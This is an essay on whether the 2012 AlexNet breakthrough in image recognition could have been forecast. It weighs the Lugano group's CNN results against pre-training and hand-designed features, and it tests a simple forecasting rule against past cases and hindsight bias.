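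Evidence on large, varied photographs was missing. None of the networks in the report took images more than 48 pixels wide. The group had shrunk the toy pictures from 108 pixels wide, partly to keep training fast. A careful reader could have guessed from this that the program would struggle with full-sized photographs.

Such a reader could even have estimated roughly when the breakthrough would come. Lugano's program would have needed about five months on one card to train a network of AlexNet's size. By the group's estimate, the price of computing fell tenfold every three to five years, so cheaper hardware would have cut this to about two weeks by sometime between 2015 and 2017. An outsider who guessed the right size of network would have predicted the breakthrough correctly but dated it three to five years too late, because Toronto's program was already about ten times as fast as Lugano's.

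In the spring of 2012, the only public result for a deep network on the full ImageNet collection came from Stanford and Google, and it favoured unsupervised pre-training. The test used 16 million colour images, according to LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*. An outsider had to weigh this result, on the relevant kind of images, against Lugano's success in training with labels alone on much smaller images.

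### Why vision researchers discounted the 2011 wins

Many vision researchers were working on problems that the contests barely tested. Malik's (2011) lecture slides, *Challenges in Visual Recognition*, list what he wanted from a vision system. It should locate an object in a photograph, outline it, label its parts and recognise what people are doing. It should also describe a scene at several levels, from "outdoor wildlife" to "tiger" to the tiger's eye. The traffic-sign and character contests supplied a cropped image of one thing and asked for one label, so even a perfect score would have solved only a small part of Malik's problem. Road signs, unlike animals, are also flat and designed to be easy to recognise.

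Vision researchers could also easily have missed the Lugano group's wins, which came at conferences on document analysis, neural networks and biomedical imaging. The group's multi-column paper appeared at CVPR only in the summer of 2012. ImageNet had released that year's training data on 16 June, so somebody persuaded by the paper had at most about three months to prepare an entry, while Krizhevsky had needed a year.

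The researchers who did hear of the wins could reasonably doubt that success on small images would carry over to larger ones. CNNs had read cheques successfully in the 1990s, but when LeCun and others tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, it "didn't go well", according to Understanding AI.

Many researchers also wanted to understand how a vision system worked, and for them a lower error rate was not enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that reviewers rejected LeCun's paper because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They added that most vision researchers assumed a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images just from labelled examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues were on the winning side of this dispute, but the vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues gave a similar account, describing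 colleagues who felt they had to be able to explain every step of their method.

Lugano's publicity may have hurt its credibility. In his March announcement, Schmidhuber credited the network with a "superhuman pixel error rate" on brain tissue. The contest's organisers considered pixel error a misleading measure, and by their official score the network did worse than a human expert. A sceptic who checked this claim had a reason to doubt Lugano's other claims, including the well-supported result on traffic signs.

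### Testing a simple forecasting rule

An outsider might have used the simple rule that if independent groups set records on small tasks with the same method, that method will win on larger tasks within five years. Groups in Lugano and New York met the condition in August 2011, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition 14 months later. But the rule comes from those events, so it needs testing on other cases.

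| Method and small task | Groups | The rule's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs on digits | LeCun's, 1998; Microsoft, 2003 | win on photographs by 2008 | not until 2012 |
| Pre-trained networks on digits and small photographs | New York, 2006; Stanford, 2010–11 | win on large photographs by 2016 | networks trained on labels alone won |
| CNNs on road signs | Lugano and New York, 2011 | win on large photographs by 2016 | AlexNet won in 2012 |

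A lecture by LeCun lists error rates on MNIST, a benchmark of digit images. His group's networks had error rates of 0.8% and 0.7% in 1998, and Simard's group at Microsoft reached 0.6% and then 0.4% in 2003. A CNN still had the lowest error on the list in 2006. CNNs led on this benchmark for years without taking over computer vision. The two groups were not fully independent, as is common in a small field, because Simard had worked with LeCun.

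The second failure matters more because it concerns the contest an outsider would have been trying to forecast. In late 2011 the rule supported pre-trained networks at least as strongly as CNNs trained on labels alone. Hand-designed features were also strong candidates, having won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011. A forecaster relying on records alone would have had three candidates to win the next contest.

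Face detection is a further but weaker warning. In a talk after AlexNet's win, LeCun (2013) listed the main methods in several fields. CNNs appear under face detection in 1993 and 1994, but the 2001 entry is a method that measures brightness differences between neighbouring rectangles and learns which differences are most useful. That method became the standard way to find faces, but a few years later the list has other hand-designed features leading in general object recognition. Neither the CNNs' early success nor the rectangle method's carried over to larger tasks within five years. The list does not show which methods held records or how many groups were involved, so it is not a strict test of the rule.

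The rule can also miss real breakthroughs. Toronto's 2009 result in speech recognition would not have triggered it because it was a slight improvement by a single group. Yet neural networks later took over the whole speech system, as Galanos and Hinton record.

These cases suggest treating a double record as evidence to be weighed. Suppose an outsider in early 2011 gave a CNN a 10% chance of winning on ImageNet by 2013. Suppose two groups are also three times as likely to set such records if the method is about to succeed on larger tasks as if it is not. The records would then raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could take the 2011 results seriously and still reasonably bet against a CNN.

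A more careful rule is to favour a method if it keeps improving with more data and computing, and if more of both will soon be available. A forecaster using this rule would have rejected CNNs in 2003, when nobody had a million labelled photographs or an easily programmable graphics card, and accepted them in 2011. But the forecaster would also have accepted pre-trained networks, because Google had plenty of data and computing and had just set a record with such networks. The rule was also written with hindsight, after CNNs had won.

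### Simultaneous discovery and hindsight

The near-tie between the Lugano and New York groups on road-sign recognition is good evidence that the ingredients were widely available, but much weaker evidence that either group foresaw the breakthrough. Neither entered ImageNet the next year, and neither seems to have publicly predicted that a CNN would soon win it.

The knowledge was also scattered among groups in New York, Lugano and Toronto. Historians can now list the ingredients because AlexNet showed which ones to combine. A list made in 2011 might have included pre-training and left out dropout.

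The chance model used for multiple discoveries would not have helped an outsider in early 2012 predict the breakthrough either. The model requires an estimate of how many searchers will succeed, and Toronto had not announced that it was training a CNN on the contest's labels.

One reply to the charge of hindsight bias is that Lugano's results were public and dated, so nobody has to rely on memory. But the results for pre-training and hand-designed features were also public and dated, and it is easier to pick out Lugano's as the ones that mattered once we know which approach won.

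Another reply is that an event can be predictable even if nobody predicts it. Vision researchers who had never looked at neural networks were bound to be surprised, so their surprise is weak evidence about what a better-informed person could have known. This is a fair point about the researcher who had followed the advice to leave neural networks alone, but it does not explain why neither LeCun nor Schmidhuber made a dated forecast. Both knew CNNs as well as anyone and would have gained from predicting their success. The lack of a forecast from either is the best evidence that the timing was hard to predict, even for specialists.

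Sutskever's decision is the strongest evidence that the breakthrough was predictable, since he identified both the dataset and the program about a year before the result. He had reasons for his belief and wasn't just guessing. But researchers are often confident enough to spend a year on a project, and historians seldom interview the ones whose projects failed. Without knowing how many others were equally sure of methods that failed, nobody can say how much weight an outsider should have given his confidence.
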